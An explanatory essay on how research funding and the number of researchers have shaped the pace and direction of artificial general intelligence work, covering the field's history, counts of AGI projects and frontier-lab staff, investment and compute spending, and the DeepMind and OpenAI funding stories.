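# How research funding and community size shape the pace and direction of artificial general intelligence research

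## What is AGI research, and how could money and numbers affect it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle about the range of intellectual tasks a person can. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one task or one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. For decades few researchers worked directly on AGI, and some of them have argued that it was slow to arrive because so few people had the money to pursue it. More recently, companies and investors have spent very large sums on general systems. Funding and the number of researchers could affect both how fast the field advances and which ideas researchers get to try.

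Narrow and general systems differ in how they handle a change of task. A person usually has to reprogram a narrow system somewhat when its context changes even a little, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). Breadth is also separate from skill. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a scale called Levels of AGI that rates the two independently, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as its example of a "virtuoso" narrow system. The science journalist George Musser compares pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

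People disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten equally weighted abilities, taken from the tests psychologists give people, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%. But Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, on the ground that the language models of the day could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

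In late 2026, AI leaders still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. That September, Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker NVIDIA, said it had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that no generally accepted test exists. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has predicted that AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Any claim that a lack of money delayed AGI therefore depends on a view of whether it has arrived. Money is also partly responsible for the confusion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the term as a "marketing and fundraising banner" that spread faster than anyone gave it a testable meaning.

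### From thinking machines to narrow problems, and back

The founders of AI were aiming for general intelligence. In 1955, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed a two-month study by ten people. They conjectured that one could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, and they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer. They wrote that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small, but the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of them.

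The summer was not enough. According to the history magazine American Heritage, by the 1970s nobody could get a computer to understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does, and researchers who had reached dead ends narrowed their goals. Some worked only on vision, others on mobile robots, and others on expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge in a single field such as medical diagnosis. Governments also cut AI budgets at various points in the 1970s and 1980s, so both the difficulty of the problem and the loss of funding pushed researchers toward narrower work.

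Many researchers who worked on narrow problems assumed that their solutions would eventually add up to a general one. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, think this is true only up to a point, because the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole. If they are right, a large field of narrow AI contributes much less to AGI than its size suggests. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) writes that the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers into AI for its first sixty years, and that their failure to reach it shows that it is very hard. The two accounts are compatible, since a person can enter the field to build a thinking machine and then spend a career on machine vision. But they give very different counts of AGI researchers, because there were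 always plenty of people who wanted to build AGI and nearly always too few who worked on it.

Some insiders expected the field to return to general intelligence. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, predicted renewed efforts to build programs with general, humanlike competence, which would use specialized programs as tools. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book by researchers with such aims, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name but settled on it because nobody had a better idea.

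Accounts of the term's origin differ slightly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001 and notes that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 paper, then unknown to Legg. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) jointly credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss himself.

In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with a nonprofit that studies AI safety, Goertzel said that one of his main goals in promoting the term was to make it easier to attract money and volunteer collaborators to his own projects. His associate Bruce Klein had failed to raise money from investors and decided that the subject needed a higher profile first. The two held a workshop in 2006, which about 40 researchers attended according to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction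 to the field that its author still updates. Yearly conferences began in 2008 and a journal in 2009. The people who gathered around these institutions are the dedicated AGI community, a far smaller group than all those now trying to build general AI.

### The main approaches

An approach is a family of methods for building AI. In symbolic AI, programmers write down knowledge and rules, and the program reasons with them. The General Problem Solver, an early example, split a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but it didn't learn from them. In the mid-1980s, Doug Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to have trained staff write out all of human common sense in formal logic.

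A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind that specifies memory, learning and reasoning and how they work together. Soar and ACT-R are the best known. Researchers who use ACT-R build models of particular tasks and compare the results with those of people doing the same tasks. Proponents of brain simulation instead try to copy the structure of the brain as faithfully as they can, but Wang notes that some biological details may be impossible to reproduce, or not worth reproducing.

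Neural networks borrow more loosely from biology. They consist of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called parameters, to improve the network's output. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers on large amounts of data. It took off around 2012, when researchers worked out how to use massive data and computing power. A large language model is a deep network initially trained to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text. Agüera y Arcas argues that this task is special because predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Joscha Bach, an early member of the AGI community, is unpersuaded. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet.

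These approaches need money for different things. Cyc's main expense was people. The main expense of training a large language model is compute, meaning computing power, which researchers count in arithmetic operations or in chips. The reason lies in the training procedure. For each word of training text, the network makes a prediction using its parameters, the procedure measures the error, and then it works backwards to find how each parameter should change. In a standard network this takes roughly six operations per parameter per word, two for the prediction and four for the correction, so that

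training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of words.

Training an illustrative model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion words of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 190 years, which is why companies run many thousands of chips at once. Making the model ten times larger and the text ten times longer multiplies the computation, and so the bill, by a hundred. These figures cover one training run and exclude the earlier experiments and the cost of serving users afterwards.

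### Pace and direction

The pace of research is how fast a field progresses, and its direction is which approaches it explores. Money can affect both, but it doesn't necessarily improve both. Suppose a funder doubles the budget of every laboratory that trains large language models and gives nothing to anyone else. Language models will probably improve sooner, but some specialists in cognitive architectures will change jobs, and their students will choose other topics. Little is lost if language models lead to AGI, but if they don't, the field will have reached a dead end faster, with fewer people left who know another approach. A funder who instead spread small grants over twenty very different projects would widen the search, but might go ten years without results to show.

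Nobody can be confident of picking the right projects in advance. Pennachin and Goertzel sorted the then current approaches into eight categories and observed that relatively few direct attempts at AGI had used neural networks. They chose to pursue their own system, Novamente, which combined elements of several approaches. But they also warned that researchers' intuitions about their own projects are unreliable, and that AGI might come from methods unrelated to any in the book.

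The pace of AGI research only makes sense relative to a goal, and AGI projects have different goals. Wang distinguishes projects that try to reproduce the structure of the brain, human behaviour, the ability to solve practical problems, a set of mental functions, or some general principle of rationality, and thinks the best way to achieve one of these goals is usually a poor way to achieve the others. A year of rapid progress in solving practical problems might therefore bring almost no progress towards reproducing the brain.

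### What the money does, and whose it is

Funding most obviously pays for salaries, which keep researchers in the field and draw in new ones. Training a researcher takes years, though, so a sudden rise in funding at first mostly moves existing researchers around. Compute can grow faster than the number of researchers, if there are chips to buy. Data also costs money, whether a laboratory licenses text, pays people to label examples or, like Cyc, has them write the knowledge out by hand. Funding can also let researchers work for years on something that may not produce a result.

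The choice of what to reward can also change a field's direction, even without adding researchers. Voss and Jovanović complain that academics gain by publishing, companies by giving impressive demonstrations that bring in the next round of funding, and nearly everyone by improving scores on existing benchmarks, the fixed public tests for comparing systems. They argue that an early version of a general system would do badly on those tests, so its builders come under pressure to tune it by hand to a narrow task. Voss has a stake in this, since his company Aigo.ai is developing a cognitive architecture, but the pressure he describes would be real even if that architecture turned out to be poor.

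The number of researchers matters partly because more people can try more things at once. It also affects which research is considered respectable. At the 2006 workshop, Goertzel discovered that many AI researchers had AGI interests, and even projects, that they kept quiet about for fear of their reputations. Bringing them into the open cost very little, since admission was free and he and Klein (mostly Klein) paid the expenses out of their own limited funds. A modest sum may therefore do a lot to make a field more legitimate.

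Funders want different things. Government agencies give grants and contracts, often for a national purpose, as with the Japanese government's Fifth Generation project and the Pentagon's work on a self-driving battlefield truck in the 1980s. Universities pay professors and leave them fairly free to choose their topics, within the limits of what their colleagues will publish and reward with promotion. Companies mostly want products. Investors want a return and may not be willing to wait for it. Philanthropists don't answer to voters or customers, so they could in principle back even the strangest ideas, but they can be cautious too. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, when McCarthy approached the Rockefeller Foundation about his summer workshop at Dartmouth, its officer Robert Morison was unsure that there would be money for such a visionary project.

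### Evidence without an experiment

The effect of funding on AI research is hard to measure because there is only one history of AI, and nobody assigned its budgets at random. Settling the question would require taking two identical research fields, giving one ten times the money, and comparing them after thirty years. Goertzel faced a similar problem when MIRI asked about his own influence. He believed that his community-building had had a serious impact, but conceded that there was no way to assess it, because nobody knows how the field would have developed without him.

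Checking whether progress and spending rose together does not solve this problem, because success attracts money and people, which then make further success more likely. Goertzel called this a chicken-and-egg problem when discussing how to start a field of AI safety research, and it applies equally to AGI. While AI budgets grew, chips also became cheaper and the internet filled up with text that anyone could train on.

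Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. They can study what happened after a government suddenly raised or cut its support. These cases are most informative when the decision had little to do with how the research was going, but the two are rarely completely unrelated. Researchers can also count researchers, papers and improvements in AI systems year by year, although the counts depend on who qualifies as an AGI researcher, and Brooks and Goertzel would draw up very different lists. Economists fit models to such counts by writing an equation that links research input to progress and finding the numbers that best match the record. They can then use the model to answer "what if" questions, but the answers are only as good as the equation's description of how research works, and several equations may fit a short record about equally well.

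Other sciences offer many more grants and fields to compare, and occasionally something close to an experiment, such as when two applicants receive almost the same score and only one gets funded. These comparisons isolate the effect of funding better than anything in the history of AI. Their results may not apply to AI, however, because few of those sciences have depended as heavily on a single purchasable input as AI now does on compute.

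## How many people work on AGI, and how much money do they have?

The number of people working on AGI depends on whom one counts: the members of a few dozen mostly small projects, the roughly 10,000 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic plus their counterparts at rival companies, or more than half a million researchers and developers around the world. Each count is defensible, but it is a mistake to use a number from one to draw a conclusion about another, for example by citing the tiny teams of 2017 to show that AGI research is short of money today.

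### Projects that set out to build AGI

The narrowest definition counts only projects whose stated aim is to build a general system. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has tried twice to list them all. Its first survey, in 2017, identified 45 active projects in 30 countries. Its second, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), identified 72 projects in 37 countries.

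The 2020 survey drew on the 2017 list, three more years of the AGI community's journal and conference proceedings, and keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar. It also used three new sources: Crunchbase, a database of companies and their investors; GitHub, where programmers share code; and suggestions from people who had read the first survey. These new sources explain nearly all of the apparent growth. They revealed projects the first survey had missed, and its total was revised to 70 projects in 36 countries. By 2020, 13 of those 70 were inactive and 15 others had joined the list, so the corrected increase was two projects over three years in which deep learning was booming.

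Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted the projects by full-time staff, with "small" meaning about five people or fewer and "large" about 50 or more. Most were small or medium-sized. The largest projects had over 100 times as many people as the smallest. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI (then a nonprofit), and two academic projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The two in Lausanne count as AGI projects only because the survey includes simulated brains as a type of AGI, which not everyone in the field does. If the other 68 projects had averaged ten full-time people each, they would have employed about 700 in total.

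About half the projects were in private companies, and universities hosted most of the rest. Nearly half were in the United States and five were in China. Only nine had identifiable military connections, mostly through grants for basic research from agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. No government was found to be pursuing AGI on a large scale.

The survey describes its count of 72 projects as a lower bound. It relied on published information and searched mainly in English, so it could easily have missed a secretive company or a laboratory that publishes only in Russian. It also excluded many projects that announced a focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it. However, many of the 72 shared staff or a parent organization, so there were fewer independent attempts at AGI than projects.

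Fitzgerald and colleagues collected their data between June and September 2020, before Anthropic existed, and OpenAI has since grown to thousands of employees. The survey is good evidence of how few people were openly trying to build AGI before the boom in large language models, but not of how many are trying in 2026.

### The frontier labs

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general models, also aim at general intelligence, though not always under that name. In its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes its purpose as developing "advanced AI" for the long-term benefit of humanity (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). If the total includes everyone who intends to build a general system, then it includes the staff of these companies, who far outnumber the people in the 2020 survey.

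OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very fast. The Information reported later in 2023 that Anthropic had grown from 85 employees at the start of the year to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. By March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* attributes those figures to two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus.

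Over the whole period, these figures imply that OpenAI's staff multiplied by about 2.2 each year and Anthropic's by about 3. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an earlier analysis of the frontier companies, likewise reports that staff at some of them at least doubled every year, while the capital they received tripled. Extrapolating these rates to 2033 would be unreasonable, since Anthropic would have more than 11 million employees by then if it kept tripling.

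Staff counts allow only rough comparisons between companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, collects them from company statements and press reports. It looks for full-time, permanent employees, which leaves out the many contractors who label data. For Google, it counts only the main AI division, Google DeepMind. This excludes the lawyers, recruiters and salespeople elsewhere in Google who serve DeepMind, whereas OpenAI's count includes its own. Because reports arrive irregularly, Epoch AI estimated revenue per employee by assuming that staff had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months.

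A bigger difficulty is that most of these employees are not researchers. Job advertisements give some idea of the mix. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the positions open in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, having grown in a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Jobs helping customers use AI made up 17% of OpenAI's openings, more than twice the share for research. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip design were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings in total and about 50 in research. It was also hiring for a consumer device and for robots. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) similarly links the company's expansion to its push to sell to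 businesses.

Research makes up 36% of Google DeepMind's job openings, while sales makes up about 40% of those at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an analysis by a newsletter writer who had Claude read the career pages. Part of the difference is organizational, since Google already has a sales force to sell DeepMind's models. The sales share is also well above Denain and Hutcheson's, because such figures depend heavily on the month and on where one draws the line between selling a product and engineering it.

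Job advertisements give only a rough idea of how many researchers a company already has, because they describe the people it wants to hire. Denain and Hutcheson also point out that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none. If existing staff had the same mix as the openings in March, Anthropic would have about 640 researchers and OpenAI about 315. If both were as heavy in research as DeepMind's openings, they would have about 1,900 and 1,600. The low figures are probably too low, because a young lab hires researchers first and salespeople once it has something to sell. A reasonable guess is that the two companies together employ between 1,000 and 3,500 researchers, a minority of whom work on safety. This range excludes the engineers who keep the training runs going, although the research depends on them.

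### Everyone who does AI research

The widest definition includes everyone who researches or builds AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), uses records from the data company Zeki, which identifies people by their visible output, such as research, shared data and new models. The 21 countries listed had about 523,000 of these authors and inventors in 2025. The United States had 220,520, or 42%, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. Switzerland and Singapore had the most relative to population, each with about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with about 65 in the United States.

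China is missing from the data, which is a serious gap because it publishes more AI research than any other country and contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, against 46 for the United States. Adding as many people for China as for the United States would bring the total to about 740,000. The charts also label the people counted as "top" authors and inventors, so there may be many more whose work was too minor to qualify.

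Very few of these people are trying to build AGI. Their most common specialties include healthcare and bioinformatics, computer vision, and software engineering. Someone who trains a network to find tumours in scans is counted the same as someone who designs a large language model. If Pennachin and Goertzel are right to doubt that narrow solutions add up to a general one, most of this work contributes little to AGI. But narrow research has produced general methods before. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was first built to translate between languages.

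Far fewer organizations work at the frontier than the size of the field suggests. Of the 95 notable AI models that Epoch AI identified for 2025, companies produced 87 on their own and universities produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. Epoch AI chooses these models by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the list is incomplete, and it leaves out academics who improve a training method without releasing a model. Still, this concentration means that nearly all of the half million work at some distance from the systems people have in mind when they argue about AGI.

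The United States has long gained AI researchers from other countries, and it still does, but far fewer than before. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year alone. Its net flow (arrivals minus departures) dropped from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, both twelve-month averages. India had the largest net loss, at about 17, and Canada, which had gained strongly around 2020, was losing about 7. Even if these are monthly figures, the United States gained only about 300 people in 2025, in a country with 220,000 AI researchers and developers. Migration at this level hardly changes the size of the field, but it could still matter a good deal if the few who move are the ones the frontier labs most want to hire.

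### Investment, data centers and research

One of the two kinds of sums usually quoted for AI is private investment in AI companies. *How much money is going into AI*, a running estimate on the news site AIAIAI.FYI, uses Crunchbase data to put this investment at $211 billion worldwide in 2025, then $242 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about $143.5 billion in the second and $102 billion in the third. The second-quarter figure is an estimate because Crunchbase said only that more than 70% of that quarter's startup funding went to AI. A few deals can make up much of such a total. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that it had $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, NVIDIA and the Japanese investor SoftBank, equal to 45% of Crunchbase's total for that quarter.

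The other kind is capital spending, mostly on data centers and the chips inside them. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $376.1 billion in 2025 and $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, because the companies' accounts do not separate AI from other uses of data centers.

AIAIAI.FYI adds investment in AI labs to cloud companies' capital spending and gets a total of about $1.8 trillion since the start of 2025, but this counts some of the money twice. A lab typically uses its investors' money to rent computers from a cloud company, which bought those computers with its capital spending. Some of the investors are also cloud companies. Amazon, for example, put up $50 billion of OpenAI's $110 billion.

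Only a small part of either total is research on general AI. Private investment goes to robotics firms, medical startups and companies that sell software built on other people's models, as well as to frontier labs and to neolabs, recent companies that put long-term research before products. Companies also don't spend all their money as soon as they raise it. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Mowshowitz. That remaining money had not yet paid for any research. Most of it will eventually go on computing, because Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

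Frontier labs were using less than half of the world's AI computing power in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so their own spending on compute is a better guide to what they can do. OpenAI spent more than $15 billion on compute in 2025, about three times its 2024 figure, according to press reports collected in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). Anthropic spent $7.3 billion. Together they spent roughly $22 billion, or about 6% of the four big technology companies' capital spending that year. The comparison is loose, since a data center lasts for years and Google and Meta do research on their own machines.

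Even $22 billion overstates research spending, because it includes the cost of answering customers' questions. The more recent bills include that cost too. From January to June 2026 Anthropic paid $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it paid in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. It then spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The totals are much easier to establish than the share that goes to research, or how labs divide that share between salaries and compute. But spending has grown so much that the exact share hardly affects the trend. Even if only a twentieth of the third-quarter bill went on research, Anthropic spent more on research computing in those three months than on all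 its computing in 2023.

| Whom one counts | Latest count | Method | Main weakness | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AGI projects | 72 projects in 37 countries (2020) | Fitzgerald and colleagues searched publications, websites and databases | Out of date; misses secretive projects and many outside the English-speaking world | The survey recorded staff, not budgets |
| Frontier labs | OpenAI about 4,500 employees (March 2026); Anthropic about 5,300 (September 2026) | Press reports and Anthropic's prospectus | Most employees are not researchers; Google's figures are not comparable | Compute bills of about $22 billion for the two in 2025, including service to customers |
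| All AI researchers and developers | About 523,000 in 21 countries (2025) | Stanford HAI used Zeki's records of people's visible output | Omits China; mostly narrow AI | $211 billion of private investment in 2025, most of it not for research |

The complaint that AGI came late because hardly anyone was paid to work on it concerns the dedicated projects, as does much of the case for funding alternatives to large language models. Estimates of how much faster progress would be with more researchers, more compute or AI assistants depend on the frontier labs, as do comparisons of safety and capabilities spending. Arguments about government budgets, or about whether a bigger field explores more ideas or fewer, concern AI researchers as a whole.

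## Was AGI delayed because too few people were paid to work on it?

More money would probably have brought general AI systems somewhat sooner, but there is little sign that it would have done so at the price, or by the methods, that the people asking for it had in mind. Their argument still deserves a careful statement, because parts of it were right at a time when few AI researchers would admit to an interest in AGI. It has four premises:

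1. Building AGI takes people who work on it directly, because solutions to narrow problems do not add up to a general one.
2. Until recently hardly anyone worked on it directly, because the salaries, grants and promotions were in narrow AI.
3. At least one of the neglected designs was good enough to succeed, and its builders lacked only money.
4. The money they needed was a small sum by the standards of governments and large companies.

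If all this is true, AGI was delayed by a lack of funding that one rich person could have provided. It is easy to show that few people worked directly on AGI, but much harder to show that any of them had a sound design. The argument fails unless at least one of them did, because more funding can't make an unsound design work.

### What Goertzel asked for and what he got

According to a summary on Centauri Dreams, a blog about space travel, Ben Goertzel said in a June 2009 interview that there was an 80% chance of a sentient AI within ten years if the work had proper funding. He put that at only $3 million a year, which comes to $30 million over ten years. He was also 80% confident of AGI without the money, so he presumably wanted it to speed up the work.

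Goertzel had been making such forecasts for some years. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expect machines to overtake human intelligence, he said that he had given a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now had seven years left, although the ten-year forecast assumed that people would really try (The New Atlantis, 2009).

In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate, the podcaster Liron Shapira suggested that Goertzel's AGI forecast had been about a decade early. Goertzel replied that his talks at the time were titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", and that humanity did not try until ChatGPT startled the people who control the resources. He now expects AGI around 2029, give or take a few years. His reply is fair, since nobody met his condition, but this also means that nobody tested the forecast.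 He could therefore move the date from 2016 to 2029 without having been wrong.

For years Goertzel received very little funding. The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, sponsored some of his early work, but Klein's search for investors had failed. In December 2017 SingularityNET, a company Goertzel leads, sold $36 million of digital tokens to the public in under a minute. Buyers had asked for $361 million worth, according to the press release in FinSMEs (2017). In *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, Goertzel wrote that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions".

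The sale raised more than the entire ten-year budget he had named in 2009, and nine years later the money has not produced AGI. This is only mild evidence against his estimate, because SingularityNET was raising money for a decentralized marketplace where developers buy and sell AI services. It had to build and run that marketplace, so it could not spend everything on research.

In *Ben Goertzel*, an interview from the years when he was developing his Novamente system, Goertzel said that most earlier AGI projects had gone wrong for "purely conceptual reasons", not for lack of hardware or funding. On this view, money matters only once somebody has the right concepts, and Goertzel believed he had them. An outsider who did not share that belief had no particular reason to expect much from $3 million a year.

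### Too few people, or the wrong approach?

Voss and Jovanović suggest that AGI had not arrived by 2023 because no project had yet combined the right theory with enough money. They also point to how few people work directly on AGI, a tiny number of the tens of thousands in AI research. They argue that the rewards for papers, demonstrations and benchmark scores keep the others away.

Even the few teams that try to build AGI tend to drift back to narrow results. A team with a good theory and patient funders may still want to show progress soon, and the quickest way is for the programmers to work out the answer themselves and build it into the system. For example, in a week they could write rules for answering questions about train timetables. The demonstration would go well, but the system would be no better at learning about anything else. Voss and Jovanović call this the "Narrow AI Trap".

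Voss and Jovanović argue both that too few people worked on AGI and that the money for AI went to the wrong approach. Either claim could be true without the other, but their definition of direct work combines them. It covers only research that forms an identified step in a detailed plan to reach AGI, and they state that research on generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, does not qualify. Their "tiny number" therefore excludes everyone who trains language models at OpenAI. Anyone who thinks language models may lead to AGI would get a far higher count.

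The claim that few people worked on AGI holds up well, at least for the years before ChatGPT. The 2020 survey of AGI projects found only 72, most of them small. In *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, the deep learning researcher Andrew Ng recalls that even in earlier days only a very small group in his field worked on algorithms that might mimic how the brain learns. But he blames hype for the silence around AGI. He says entrepreneurs founded companies on the argument that even a 1% chance of success would be worth a great deal, and the hype made many respectable scientists avoid the subject, much as they had avoided cold fusion. If he is right, some of the fundraising for AGI drove away people who might have worked on it.

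It has held up much worse as a claim about the approach. Voss and Jovanović thought it "extremely unlikely" that large language models would grow into AGI with relatively minor enhancements. Their reasons included the models' lack of robust reasoning and inability to keep learning after training. The objection about reasoning has aged badly, since even Goertzel, who is no champion of language models, told Shapira that they do mathematics, work out new theories in physics and control robots. The objection about learning has held up better, because companies still train a model, freeze its parameters and then sell it. Goertzel doubts that this will lead to AGI.

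He also points out that companies no longer rely on a language model alone. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, surrounds the model with some 600,000 lines of other software, and systems for mathematics pair a model with a program that checks its proofs. Researchers on cognitive architectures had long argued that an intelligent system needs several parts working together, so they can claim some credit. But general ability came mostly from big neural networks, not from their systems. A funder who had moved money from neural networks to cognitive architectures ten years ago might well have delayed general AI.

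### How DeepMind and OpenAI got their money

The best evidence for the underfunding argument comes from two organizations that pursued AGI and found people to fund it. Fortune (2026) describes DeepMind as the first company to aim at AI that could rival or exceed human intelligence. Goertzel's first AI company, Webmind, arguably had that goal earlier, since the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky once visited to tell its staff that they should stop. But DeepMind was the one that raised substantial funding.

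DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, came out of the AGI community. When Legg and Demis Hassabis went to America to look for capital, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. This account comes from *Book Review*, millicosm's article on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Thiel invested in 2010. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn explains that he stayed out of the first round, and that his fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

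Even DeepMind, the AGI company with the best connections, could not comfortably pay for its research out of private investment. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong forum article about Mallaby's history, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because the idea was so unfashionable. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis disliked fundraising, and in 2014 he sold the company to Google. Facebook had offered more, but Google convinced him that it would supply enough computing power.

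OpenAI began partly as a response to Google's lead. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a "Manhattan Project for AI", reasoning that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and proposed starting with seven to ten people. Both emails appear in *OpenAI Email Archives*, which draws mostly on the later lawsuit between the two men.

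Altman first asked Musk for $30 million over five years, according to trial evidence in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Goertzel had wanted the same total for ten years. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million altogether, but Musk thought this would sound hopeless and told them to announce $1 billion. OpenAI (2015) announced $1 billion in commitments in *Introducing OpenAI*, and added that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. The nonprofit received far less than $1 billion, with under $45 million coming from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024) in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. Michigan Public (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million.

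In early 2017 the founders changed their minds about the cost of AGI, concluding that it would take vast amounts of computing and billions of dollars a year. OpenAI published this account while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it may reflect hindsight, but Musk also said in a court filing, quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, that in 2017 the founders came to fear AGI would need more than donations could provide. Musk left in February 2018, and that December he warned the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it by 2023.

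Both histories support a version of the underfunding argument. A few people who wanted to build AGI found backers, and their companies became leaders of the field. The AGI community gave DeepMind a founder and an introduction to its first big investor. Google's purchase of DeepMind then helped provoke the creation of OpenAI. Goertzel's efforts to make the subject respectable may have done more for AGI than his own designs. The companies also needed few people at first. OpenAI had 55 staff in July 2017, not many more than the 40 or so researchers at Goertzel's 2006 workshop.

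But the money went into neural networks, and although the two labs shared a goal, they still had to work out how best to use the networks. DeepMind underestimated the gains from scaling around 2019, as *Book review* notes, and fell behind for a while.

### Would more money have helped in 2009?

Even a funder who believed in AGI in 2009 might not have been able to get it built, because computers were too slow. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, took this view in a July 2017 email, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He wrote that neural networks, among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, had been right all along but had needed modern hardware to work. He thought slow computers might explain every past failure.

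Sutskever was asking for hardware at the time, and in the same email he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. He had been less sure in February 2016, when he told Musk that AI was out of reach because researchers lacked key ideas, and that he couldn't tell whether computers were also too slow. In 2017 he still thought several ideas were missing, but he expected researchers to find them quickly once they had the machines to run the experiments.

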